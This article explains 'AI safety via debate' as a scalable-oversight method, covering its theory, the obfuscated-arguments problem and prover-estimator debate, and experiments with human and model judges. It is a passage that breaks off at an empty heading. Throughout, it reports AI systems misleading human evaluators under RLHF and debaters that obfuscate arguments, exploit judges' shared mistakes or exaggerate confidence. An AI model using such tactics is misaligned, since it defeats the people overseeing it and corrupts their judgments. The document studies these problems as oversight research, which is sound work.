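# AI safety via debate as a remedy for human evaluators being fooled

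## The 2018 proposal and how the debate game works

AI safety via debate is a proposed method of training AI systems. Two systems argue about a question in front of a human judge, and training rewards the one the judge picks as the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written while the three were at OpenAI, introduced the method as a way for people to supervise systems that know more, or reason better, than they do. Researchers call this general problem scalable oversight.

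Developers ordinarily train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and training makes the preferred kinds of answer more frequent. This process depends on the raters' judgement to favour correct answers. If they cannot tell a correct answer from one that is merely convincing, training can make convincing but wrong answers more frequent. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) mathematically analysed one version of this problem, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. Raters who favour agreement can pass that bias on to the reward model, and stronger optimisation then amplifies whatever is over-represented among the highest-scoring answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong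 and colleagues (2024) measured a broader effect. They trained a small language model on questions about long passages and gave human evaluators three minutes to check each answer. The model barely became more accurate, but the share of its wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% before training to 65.1% after it.

Current systems persuade far better than that small model did. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders over 18,978 text conversations. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the policy issues themselves and prepared for about eight hours, shifted people's attitudes by 8.3 percentage points. The AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more. Listeners were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had made things up barely correlated (r = 0.05)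 with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Most of the effect on attitudes had faded five to ten months later, but that helps little here because training uses the verdict an evaluator gives at the time.

No one argued the other side in any of these conversations, though. The AI systems' lead over the debaters, whom the researchers had coached by then, disappeared when the researchers held the AI to human message lengths and writing speeds. Much of the lead therefore probably came from the volume of claims. The debate game supplies an opponent and keeps statements short.

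### The rules

In its simplest form the game runs as follows.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which debater wins. The instruction might be to pick whichever one said the most useful true thing.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, which makes the game zero-sum.

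Each debater picks its own answer, and both may pick the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Many experiments instead assign one debater the true answer and the other a false one. Irving and colleagues considered softening the zero-sum reward by giving both debaters a bonus when both are honest, but thought this would make matters worse. Nobody has an independent test of honesty on which to base the bonus, so the debaters could collude on a pair of lies that fit together. The zero-sum reward protects the judge by giving each debater a reason to expose the other.

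Irving described how he arrived at this design in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019). He had been thinking about training one model to answer questions and another to explain the answers. But the explanations might also be hard to follow, so he would need a third model to explain them, and so on with no obvious end. Then AlphaGo reached very strong play at the board game Go, partly by searching through possible lines of play during training. If the second model instead looks for flaws in the answer, and the third looks for flaws in that criticism, the series of models becomes a two-player game, which machine learning had just proved very good at playing.

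Debate is a training method. A single model can play both sides against itself, which keeps the debaters equally strong. Human attention is limited, so another model can learn to predict human verdicts and judge most of the games. After training, the system does not have to debate, because its first move in any game is to state an answer, and a user can stop there. In the interview, Irving mentioned more cautious options. The system could run a thousand simulated debates on the question before answering, or the user could judge a few debates in person to see why the answer holds up. The word "debate" is used for an unrelated technique too, in which several models discuss a question while answering it, to improve the result. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) also distinguishes that technique from debate as a training protocol with a weak judge.

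### The central claim

The proposal depends on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues consider it an empirical question whether this holds in a given setting, and they do not present the claim as a theorem.

If lying is harder than refuting a lie, a debater that opens with a false answer will usually lose to an equally skilled opponent, who gains by exposing it. Training will then push debaters towards true answers. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither player could do better by changing only its own. The authors hope that in every Nash equilibrium of the debate game, both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, while looking for details and counterarguments that the other has missed. They also hope that ordinary training methods can get close to such an equilibrium and stay there. This doesn't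 follow from the first hope, since two debaters that have become honest might lose the skill of catching lies, and lying could then win debates again. Finally, they hope that the resulting systems are about as capable as systems trained without any such safeguard, because otherwise developers would have a reason not to use debate.

### One line of argument for a whole tree

The paper's running example is the question of where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, proposes Alaska, but the judge cannot know whether somewhere better exists. The other debater, Bob, proposes Bali, which is warmer, and the judge now leans towards Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, which the judge had not considered. Alaska is ahead again until Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The game stops when one debater sees no further statement that would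 change the judge's mind and gives up, not when the judge feels sure, because the judge could have felt sure after the second statement and again after the third.

A full answer to the question would also have to cover the beaches, the weather in February, Hawaii, and every reply to every point about each of them. These possible arguments form a tree that branches wherever a debater could have said something else, and the tree is far too large to show anyone. A debate follows a single path through it. That path can stand in for the whole tree because at each fork the debater had every reason to take the strongest option. For example, if Bob had a stronger objection to Alaska than suggesting Bali, he should have used it.

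Go works the same way. A novice cannot tell whether a champion program's move is good, but can ask a second copy of the program for the best countermove, then ask the first copy for its reply, and continue to the end of the game, where counting the score takes no expertise. The correct opening move depends on the entire tree of possible games, but a single game between strong players is evidence about it. The evidence is weaker when the players are less skilled, and a game between two beginners would reveal very little about the best opening.

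This economy requires some rules that would seem unfair among people. A debater who changes argument midway loses. If Alice proposes Alaska, Bob counters with Bali, and Alice switches to Hawaii, Bob should win, because she has in effect admitted that Bali beat Alaska. A debater can also win by refuting just one of an opponent's points, even if the others were good. In competitive debating between humans, debaters lose marks for leaving a point unanswered. "AI safety via debate" acknowledges that a human judge might find this rule unnatural and go on believing an emotionally powerful point after the debater who made it was caught misleading on another.

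The same idea lets a judge evaluate a long answer through a short debate. In the interview, Irving gave the example of a 300-page book with a malicious argument buried in the middle. The judge does not have to read the whole book, because the opposing debater, who has written a rival book, only has to point to the bad passage and win the argument about it. If that reliably works, the best opening move is to write a book with no such passage.

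### What a weak judge could decide in theory

Irving and colleagues made the picture of paths and trees precise using three classes of problems from computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them.

P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as its square or cube. NP contains the problems for which a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if the proof is hard to find. One example is deciding whether some setting of true and false values satisfies a long logical formula, since a computer can quickly check any setting it is given. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Because a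 computer can reuse memory, it needs only a modest amount to work through an exponentially long list one item at a time.

PSPACE includes all of NP, and NP includes all of P. Most researchers believe both inclusions are strict, but they lack a proof. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, still called P≠NP a conjecture in late November 2026, the day after Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of its algebraic analogue. If the classes were equal, a polynomial-time judge could in principle do without the debaters.

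Now replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time and returns true or false. If H has to answer the question q alone, it can handle the problems in P. If one AI system may hand it a piece of evidence x, the answer is "yes" exactly when some x exists that makes H(q, x) true. In symbols this is ∃x H(q, x), and it covers NP. Next let an opponent reply with y. Alice wins only if she has a statement x that survives every possible reply, which is ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where ∀ stands for "for all". This formula reaches problems beyond those of the previous one (again assuming that the classes differ). With more turns the formula keeps alternating:

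∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …)

Alice chooses the statements marked ∃ and Bob chooses those marked ∀. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, formulas of this form can express exactly the problems in PSPACE. This was already a textbook result, and it gives a very short proof of the theorem that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play in the debate game gives the right answer.

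### Counting primes by debate

An example in the paper is counting the prime numbers up to some large limit. To take a smaller case, there are 25 primes up to 100, and 15 of them are up to 50. If Alice answers 26, the rules also require her to state the count up to 50. If she gives the true figure, 15, she is claiming 11 primes between 51 and 100, where there are only 10. If she gives 16, the count for the lower half is false. At least one of the two counts must be false, because they have to add up to 26.

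Bob names the half that is wrong, and Alice has to split it in turn. Say she chose 15, so that the dispute moves to the upper half. If she then truthfully puts the count up to 75 at 21, she must claim five primes between 76 and 100, where there are four. One way for the rest of the game to go is this:

| Split | Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1–100 | 26 | 25 |
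| 1 | 51–100 | 11 | 10 |
| 2 | 76–100 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 76–88 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 76–82 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 80–82 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 80–81 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 81 | 1 | 0 |

After seven splits, Alice is committed to claiming that 81 is prime. The judge notices that 81 is 9 times 9, and Bob wins. If Alice had said 25 at the start, Bob would have ended up at a number she was right about, whichever halves he challenged.

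The judge has done some addition and subtraction and tested one number. Doubling the limit adds one split, so a count up to 2¹⁰⁰, a 31-digit number, would take about a hundred splits. Bob's task is much harder, because he has to know at every split which half contains the error. If he can't tell, the method doesn't help the judge.

The judge generally needs to look at only a small part of the debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that, for the problems debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits of the transcript a suitably designed judge must inspect grows only logarithmically with the question's length.

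Irving and colleagues said explicitly that their complexity results are only analogies, and they did not expect any practical machine-learning system to solve all of PSPACE. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who play perfectly, and a judge that is slow but never wrong. No human judge or trained model meets those assumptions. Irving and colleagues concluded only that a supervisor's weakness need not, in principle, limit what a system can safely learn to do. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that training may not find a winning strategy for the debater with the right answer, even if one exists.

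### The digit experiment

"AI Safety via Debate" reports one formal experiment, which used images because the language models of 2018 could not hold a useful argument. The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each image. It was trained beforehand on random selections of bright pixels and then left fixed, because training it alongside the debaters would have assumed access to the truth that debate is supposed to uncover. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels and 48.2% of the time when given four.

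The debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels until the judge had seen a total of either six or four. In one version, the liar had to name a digit at the start and stick to it, and the judge compared only the two named digits. In the other, the liar didn't have to commit to a digit and won if the judge chose any wrong one.

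| Pixels shown | Judge with random pixels | Debate, liar not committed | Debate, liar committed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

Debate helped in both versions, but commitment made a large difference. When the liar had to commit to one wrong digit, such as a 6, the honest debater could look for pixels that ruled out that digit and ignore the other wrong digits. For an image to count as a win, the honest debater had to beat all nine possible lies, each in a separate game, so the improvement did not come from giving the judge two options instead of ten. Without commitment, the benefit could nearly disappear. In the four-pixel game, the honest debater won 51.0% of the time when it had to move first, hardly more often than the judge identified the digit correctly from random pixels.

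OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language post that accompanied the paper, offers an intuition for the gain: an image probably contains more pixels that point convincingly to the true digit than to a false one. The lies that did succeed clustered on 8 and 9; it was easy, for instance, to pass off a 5 as an 8. The authors suspected that this happened because debaters could reveal only bright pixels. The best proof that a digit is not an 8 is a dark spot where an 8 would have a stroke, and the honest debater could not show one.

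The experiment tested the central claim under favorable conditions. The judge was a classifier that had no opinions about the answer and could not be swayed by rhetoric, whereas "AI safety via debate" notes the concern that human judges might believe whatever they want to hear. A dishonest debater could select real pixels misleadingly but could not invent any, while in a verbal argument it can invent nearly everything. The debaters were also not trained, but chose their moves with a search procedure that could query the judge thousands of times per move. This approximates ideal play and leaves open whether a learning system would arrive at honesty on its own.

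*AI safety via debate* also describes a website where people could play a looser version of the game in words. Two human debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, the judge does not, and each debater may reveal one genuine pixel during the argument. If Alice says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye, Bob has to invent another explanation, perhaps that it is a blade of grass. Alice can reply that grass would also leave green above or below the spot, and the argument narrows until a single pixel settles it. The honest player usually won these informal games, even though the organisers usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to give the liar a fair chance. The debaters could say anything, but they could not fake the pixels they revealed. Formal tests in language came later, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026)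 reviews many of them.

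## Theoretical objections and the attempts to answer them

The 2018 theorem assumes that the debaters miss nothing and that the judge never makes a mistake. Since then, theorists have mostly studied how much of the result holds when one of those assumptions fails. The most troublesome failure appeared in debates between people.

### Errors that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. Debaters defending wrong answers had several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop each one. Dishonest debaters could dodge questions, so the new rules made both sides commit to explicit claims and then argue about one disputed claim at a time. They could also say something ambiguous early on and later pick whichever meaning was convenient. The remedy for AI debaters was to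 save a copy of the debater at the moment it made the statement and let the opponent question that copy. The copy would not have seen the rest of the debate, so it could not tailor its answers to it.

Barnes and Christiano found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, in which a debater splits the case for a false conclusion into so many steps that neither side can find the faulty one. A dishonest debater can build such an argument without special knowledge. It picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if its answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It then supports that claim in the same way, and so on. Eventually it is either defending something true or relying on many plausible false claims, and it doesn't need to know which claims are false.

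Suppose a false proof has 1,000 steps and only one of them is wrong. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false, perhaps because it has a good proof of the opposite, but it doesn't know which step is wrong, so it can only challenge steps at random. One challenge has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the error. Even 500 challenges would expose it only half the time, and the judge would have to read half of the proof, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary. The honest debater's most accurate reply is that each step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

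A judge who distrusts every long argument that the opponent disputes will also reject true proofs. A dishonest opponent can respond to a true proof just as an honest one responds to a false proof of the same length, by saying that there is an error somewhere but it can't say where. Checking one step rarely helps the judge, because the step will be sound in the true proof and also 999 times out of 1,000 in the false one. A judge who accepts a proof after finding one sound step will therefore nearly always accept the false proof, while one who doesn't find that sufficient will reject the true proof too.

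Honest arguments can be very long. Barnes and Christiano mapped out honest arguments for two physics questions, and one had reached around 30 claims with less than half of it expanded. The two debaters differed only slightly on the claims left for the judge to decide. Their largest disagreement was over a claim that one debater considered about 100% likely and the other 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which the researchers thought was probably too much to ask.

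They also gave an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number that mathematicians know to be composite, although nobody had found its factors. A debater who wants to pass it off as prime can split the range where the smaller factor must lie into two halves and claim that neither contains a factor. At least one of those claims is false, but an opponent who always knew which half to challenge could keep halving the range and find the factor after about a thousand rounds, which would solve a problem that cryptographers rely on being hard. The honest debater can still explain that finding factors is much harder than checking a proof that the number is composite, so failing to find an error in the argument for primality means less than failing to find one in the proof. The researchers saw no comparable way to tell the physics arguments apart.

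"Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem" concludes that a judge can trust a long argument only if the debaters could find a single flaw in it if one existed, or if the conclusion stands unless many steps are wrong. It expresses doubt that many important decisions have arguments of either kind. An expert may be justifiably 90% confident in an answer because of long experience and concepts that a layperson lacks, yet be unable to write down checkable steps that support the same confidence.

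### Debaters with limited computing power

Obfuscation would be harmless if debaters had unlimited computing power, as the 2018 theorem assumes, because the honest debater would find the error. According to Barnes and Christiano, limiting debaters to polynomial time shrinks the set of problems on which a judge can trust the outcome from PSPACE to MA, the class of problems whose answers come with a written proof that a fast, randomised checker can verify.

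*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes a protocol for honest debaters with limited computation. The debater who makes a claim has to write out the full argument for it in steps that a human could judge, instead of repeatedly splitting it into smaller claims. In the example above, the honest critic then reads all 1,000 steps, finds the bad one and shows it to the judge, who still has to look at very little. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the protocol guarantees that the honest debater needs only polynomial computation and that exponential resources give a dishonest one no advantage.

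This works only when the full argument is short enough to write down. Checking every number up to 2¹⁰⁰ for primality would take about 10³⁰ steps, so the prime-counting debate described earlier is impractical in this form. Ordinary work reaches this limit sooner. A system that proposes a large change to software would have to explain in writing why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. In the original kind of debate, the critic could go straight to one doubtful function and ignore the rest.

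### Putting probabilities on the steps

To keep that efficiency, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to splitting claims but makes the critic's job easier by no longer requiring it to find the error. The debaters are Alice, the prover, and Bob, the estimator.

1. Alice answers the question and splits her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
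3. Alice picks one of Bob's probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The debate moves to that subclaim, which Alice splits in turn, until the dispute reaches something a human can judge.

The game is still zero-sum, with payoffs between −1 and 1. Alice has to show that Bob's probabilities are wrong in the direction she named. If neither can find a flaw, Bob wins. In the older protocol, the critic chose which subclaim to attack, so a flaw that nobody could find helped the debater who had hidden it.

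In the false proof with one bad step among 1,000, Bob can give each step a 99.9% probability of being correct. Those estimates are consistent with a false conclusion, because a thousand risks of 0.1% add up to one expected error. Bob wins without finding the error, because Alice doesn't know where it is either and so can't point to an estimate that is badly wrong.

The general proof uses the same idea. Bob only needs probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the true ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that he can produce them with not much more computation than Alice uses, by repeatedly playing Alice's own strategy against itself. Alice's strategy must be fixed before he can do this, so their theorem makes her the leader in the game and Bob the follower. The theorem guarantees that an honest Bob wins on average against a dishonest Alice, even if she has obfuscated her argument.

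An honest Alice has a harder time. If she has a true proof of 1,000 steps and a dishonest Bob again assigns each step a probability of 99.9%, she can truthfully object that any one of these figures is too low, but only by a tenth of a percentage point. Together, these small reductions remove all the support for her conclusion. The guarantee for an honest prover therefore requires a condition called stability, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims must not have a large effect on whether the original claim holds.

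A long argument fails this test if every step has to be right, but it can pass if it has some redundancy. If the conclusion needs only 900 of the 1,000 steps to be right, then lowering every probability by 0.1 percentage points produces one expected error, and the chance of more than 100 errors is below 1%. In the software example, Alice can supply enough tests that the code probably works even if Bob doubts each individual test.

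The first version of the paper mistakenly defined stability using conditional probabilities (the probability of one subclaim given others), so the main theorem did not follow. Three of the July 2026 version's authors found and fixed the mistake, and that version uses the probability of each subclaim taken separately.

Stability affects the protocol's usefulness but not its safety. If every efficient way of splitting a true claim is unstable, Alice loses even though she is right. She needs only one stable way, and training would reward her for finding it. The guarantee also covers only questions for which both a "yes" and a "no" have a proof that someone could check step by step with access to human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that people should be suspicious of any argument that depends on combining many imprecise claims very precisely. That seems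 right as advice to a judge, but Barnes and Christiano had already suspected that many of the most important decisions lack robust arguments, and the theorem does not make such arguments more common. It replaces the risk of accepting obfuscated falsehoods with the risk of rejecting true claims that have only delicate arguments, which is a good trade if the system can leave some questions unanswered.

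### Judges who make predictable mistakes

All of these guarantees assume that the judge answers the final, simple questions correctly. People get some of them wrong, and it matters a great deal whether their errors are random.

If nine judges each have an independent 20% chance of error on a question, their majority vote is wrong only about 2% of the time, and adding more judges reduces the figure further. But if all the judges share the same mistaken belief, the vote is wrong on every question that depends on it, however many judges take part.

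A dishonest debater can also search for a mistaken belief that judges share. Suppose judges share a mistake about one claim in 100. If the debater can choose among 100 ways of building its argument, each ending at a different claim, the chance that at least one ends at a mistaken belief is about 63% (assuming the claims are independent). A low average error rate therefore offers little protection when a debater can choose where the argument ends. Researchers call exploiting such errors judge hacking. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) showed that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win.

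In 2018, Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to evaluate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge strongly believes, the other's refutation may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. The complexity argument suggests that debate works well when the judge's ability is above some threshold, but whether people are above it is an empirical question.

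"AI safety via debate" lists several remedies in case people are not good enough judges. Developers could take a majority vote of randomly chosen judges, or give more weight to the better ones. The paper cites Stanovich and West (1997), who could partly predict people's belief bias from their cognitive ability and open-mindedness. Instructions may also matter, since Kahan (2014) found that people could score higher on science tests when the wording directed them to what is known rather than what they believe. Judges might improve with teaching or practice. Finally, it may be enough to know which questions people judge badly and not use debate for those.

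Most of these remedies require measuring judges against known answers, but debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows. A judge who does well on test questions may still have a blind spot about the real ones. Irving and colleagues point out that strong debaters would probably learn to influence the judge's bias, which helps if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify and does harm otherwise.

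Voudouris and colleagues argued that diverse juries could mitigate the problem. If three judges each have a different false belief, a dishonest debater who exploits one of those beliefs wins only one vote. To win a majority, the debater needs a false belief that two judges share. Diversity therefore matters more than the number of judges, and nine people with the same education and politics may offer little more protection than one. The remedy fails when nearly everyone shares the mistake, and it multiplies the human time each verdict takes.

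*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proved that the judge needs to inspect only a small part of the transcript, an amount the paper calls the "debate query complexity". It may therefore be practical to have many people check each piece. But systematic errors also become more serious, because the verdict depends on a few judgements and a debater needs to corrupt only those.

Short statements offer some protection against cruder manipulation. Irving and colleagues considered whether a very capable system could talk a person into doing something dangerous. They thought a single short sentence was unlikely to succeed, so the system would need several turns, which would give its opponent a chance to point out the manipulation and win. This assumes that the opponent recognises the attempt and can explain it before it succeeds.

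### From winning debates to being honest

Even a careful, unbiased judge may not understand what the argument is about. The 2018 paper gives the example of a proof thousands of pages long in an area of mathematics that the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The debate narrows to one inference, about whether a certain "free functor" is unique. Both debaters agree that it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. The judge doesn't know what these terms mean, but can see that the free functor must therefore be unique and that Alice is wrong.

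Irving and colleagues expected this example to leave readers uneasy. It works because the judge can handle the unfamiliar terms mechanically, but much expert reasoning uses concepts that nobody knows how to formalise, or weighs several kinds of evidence against each other, while a debate follows a single line of argument. One debater could summarise the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. Irving and colleagues were confident that this works when the parts combine by something as simple as addition, but unsure about other cases.

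Chance events cause a related difficulty. Suppose Alice has to predict the outcome of a process with random steps, and she reports 20 coin tosses that all came up heads. A judge who looks at any one toss sees nothing wrong, yet the whole sequence has a probability of less than one in a million. Here Bob could point to the total number of heads. For more complicated processes, he may have no such simple statistic to point to, and the 2018 paper left open how to design a natural debate for them.

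In such cases the best outcome is an admission of ignorance. The judge should reward a debater for saying that it doesn't know, but only if it can defend that claim against an opponent who says the question has an answer. Otherwise a debater could plead ignorance about everything. The authors considered honest ignorance acceptable and successful lies potentially disastrous, but noted that developers may not be able to tell when a debater that should have admitted ignorance has won with a confident answer instead.

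Another objection is that a debater trained only to win has reasons to do things other than tell the truth. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a claim that has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge favours whoever gave more probability to the actual outcome, the exaggerator wins 98 times out of 100. They proposed a scoring rule based on the logarithm of the stated probability. Under this rule, the exaggerator scores about 0.02 points more than the honest debater in each of the 98 cases and about 5.3 points less in each of the other two, so the honest debater scores higher on average. Irving and colleagues noticed a similar temptation for a debater that is behind. A narrow loss is penalised as much as a heavy one, so the debater may as well gamble, for instance by making a misleading claim. A graded score in place of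 a plain win or loss would discourage this, but the judge would have to make finer judgements.

Training could also fail to settle on honest play if honest debaters forget how to catch lies. Developers can sometimes prevent this by making a system play against older versions of itself, as the first version of AlphaGo did. Later versions played even better without this, and Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that explained when self-play converges. Real debaters will in any case play imperfectly. The hope is that near-perfect debaters would sometimes overlook an argument but not try to mislead, though Irving and colleagues conceded that this hope was "far from a solid argument".

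A more basic objection is that rewarding a system for convincing people seems to train it to deceive them. "AI safety via debate" answers that other methods have the same problem, because any system trained by reinforcement learning can learn to fool whatever rewards it. This is true, and the evidence about RLHF supports it, but it defends debate only relative to the alternatives. An opponent helps only if it is about as capable as the liar, which self-play with a single model is supposed to ensure, and if exposing a lie changes the verdict.

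*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton and colleagues, 2025), from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, sets out what else would have to hold. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one combines debate with exploration guarantees, a solution to obfuscated arguments and good human input. Together these are supposed to solve outer alignment, the problem of making the training reward favour the behaviour people want. Exploration matters because training can only reinforce arguments that the system tries. Elasky and colleagues also list convergence as an assumption, meaning that training has to arrive at the strategies the theory describes. Prover-estimator debate, published the same year, addresses obfuscated arguments, and juries might improve the human input, but neither provides exploration or convergence.

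How much one expects from debate depends partly on how hard one thinks the whole alignment problem is. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records a discussion of scalable oversight at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026 between Geoffrey Irving, by then chief scientist of a new organisation called Resolution, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky opened by saying that he expected "superalignment", the alignment of systems far more capable than people, to be beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement. If Yudkowsky is right, a sound debate protocol would not be enough, because the same institutions would have to choose the judges, run the training and establish that the remaining conditions of the safety case hold.

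## Experiments on whether debate makes judges more accurate

Theory doesn't settle whether debate makes real judges more accurate, because that depends on how well people and models argue and listen. Since 2022 researchers have tested this, mostly with two-option questions whose answers they already know, so that they can count how often the judge is right. In the experiments below, the debaters are people or models that follow instructions and aren't trained on the judge's verdicts.

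The results depend heavily on what debate is compared with. In direct answering, the judge sees the question and the possible answers and decides alone. In consultancy, a single consultant argues for one answer, and the judge may question the consultant. The experimenter usually assigns the consultant's answer, which is wrong half of the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which a person has to evaluate a system that may be trying to mislead them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that ordinary chatbot use has the same structure, since one model argues for its answer and a person decides whether to accept it.

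If debate beats consultancy, an untrustworthy adviser does less harm when it has an opponent, but the judge is better off listening to the AI systems only if debate beats direct answering, where the judge decides alone. For example, if a judge is right 70% of the time alone, 60% with a consultant and 68% with two debaters, debate beats consultancy by eight points but leaves the judge two points less accurate than with no AI advice.

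### Judges who cannot read the text

The simplest way to give debaters an advantage over the judge is to let them read something that the judge can't. Most of these experiments use QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions, many of them about science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. The earliest attempts hid the story only partly. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave judges 90 seconds with the story and found that an argument for each answer did not make them more accurate. The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added counterarguments and raised the limit to five minutes, but the arguments still did not help.

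Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judges completely. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Debaters could quote short passages, which the software highlighted to show the judge they were genuine. The judge could ask questions and chose when to stop, losing a little of their score for each extra round. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates were about a third shorter than consultancies, and the average debate revealed 3.5% of the story.

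Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant, who had no opponent to bring it up. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had not made good use of the evidence in the story, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. Michael and colleagues argued that more skilled debaters should therefore make debate more accurate, while more skilled consultants would hide evidence better and make consultancy less accurate.

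That is plausible, but each percentage is based on only about 25 mistaken verdicts, and the dishonest debaters would become more skilled too. The comparison was also not perfectly controlled, because the researchers added consultancy four months after they started collecting debates.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate lost its advantage, and judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted much less of the story than people did and often repeated quotes it had already used. It was also bad at deceiving judges, so an opponent had little to add. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, and only 74% of the time when it defended the right one.

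A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results with models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used the same kind of question, with GPT-4 Turbo as the main debater. They limited each debate and consultancy to 900 words in total, so that neither gave the judge more to read.

| Condition | Human judges | Model judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
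| Direct answering | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

These models are now long out of date, but debate clearly helped. A model judge did barely better with a consultant than by guessing, while debate closed about 60% of the gap between a judge that knew nothing about the story and one that could read it. Human judges could also tell fairly well when their verdicts were reliable. When the researchers discarded verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and accuracy on those was 94%.

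### What persuasive debaters do to accuracy

Khan and colleagues also made their debaters more persuasive, to see whether the judge would become less accurate. They measured persuasiveness by win rate, the share of debates in which the judge picks a debater's answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so each pair of debaters argued every question twice, with the sides swapped. The researchers then converted win rates into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of games. These calculations don't require knowing the right answer, so developers could use the same measure on questions they can't answer themselves.

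The experimenters used best-of-N sampling to make arguments more persuasive. A model writes N versions of an argument (16, for example), and a second model, which, like the judge, can't see the story, picks the one that looks most convincing. The judge reads only that version. This imitates some of the pressure of training without changing the model.

Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, and less accurate as consultants did. Selection improved arguments for both answers, but debaters gained more when they had the right answer and consultants gained more when they had the wrong one. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at defending true answers and bad at defending false ones, which left more room to improve arguments for false answers. A consultant's false argument goes unchallenged, whereas a debater's faces an opponent that selection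 has also improved and that can quote the passage contradicting it. The stronger debaters used more genuine quotes.

A tool checked each of the debaters' quotes against the story and marked it as verified or unverified, and the researchers told judges to trust only verified quotes. The model judge's accuracy fell when debaters could argue but not quote, because a liar could make up whatever story it needed. Accuracy was higher when debaters could only quote than when they could both quote and argue. So in this experiment, the debaters' arguments helped the liar on balance, while their competition to select evidence helped the judge. Debaters in the 2018 digit experiment were also limited to selecting evidence, since they could choose pixels but not invent them. Khan and colleagues expected useful forms of debate to need some equivalent of verified quotes, such as trusted sources or experimental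 data, and acknowledged that a model may know things it cannot cite.

### Judges who can see everything

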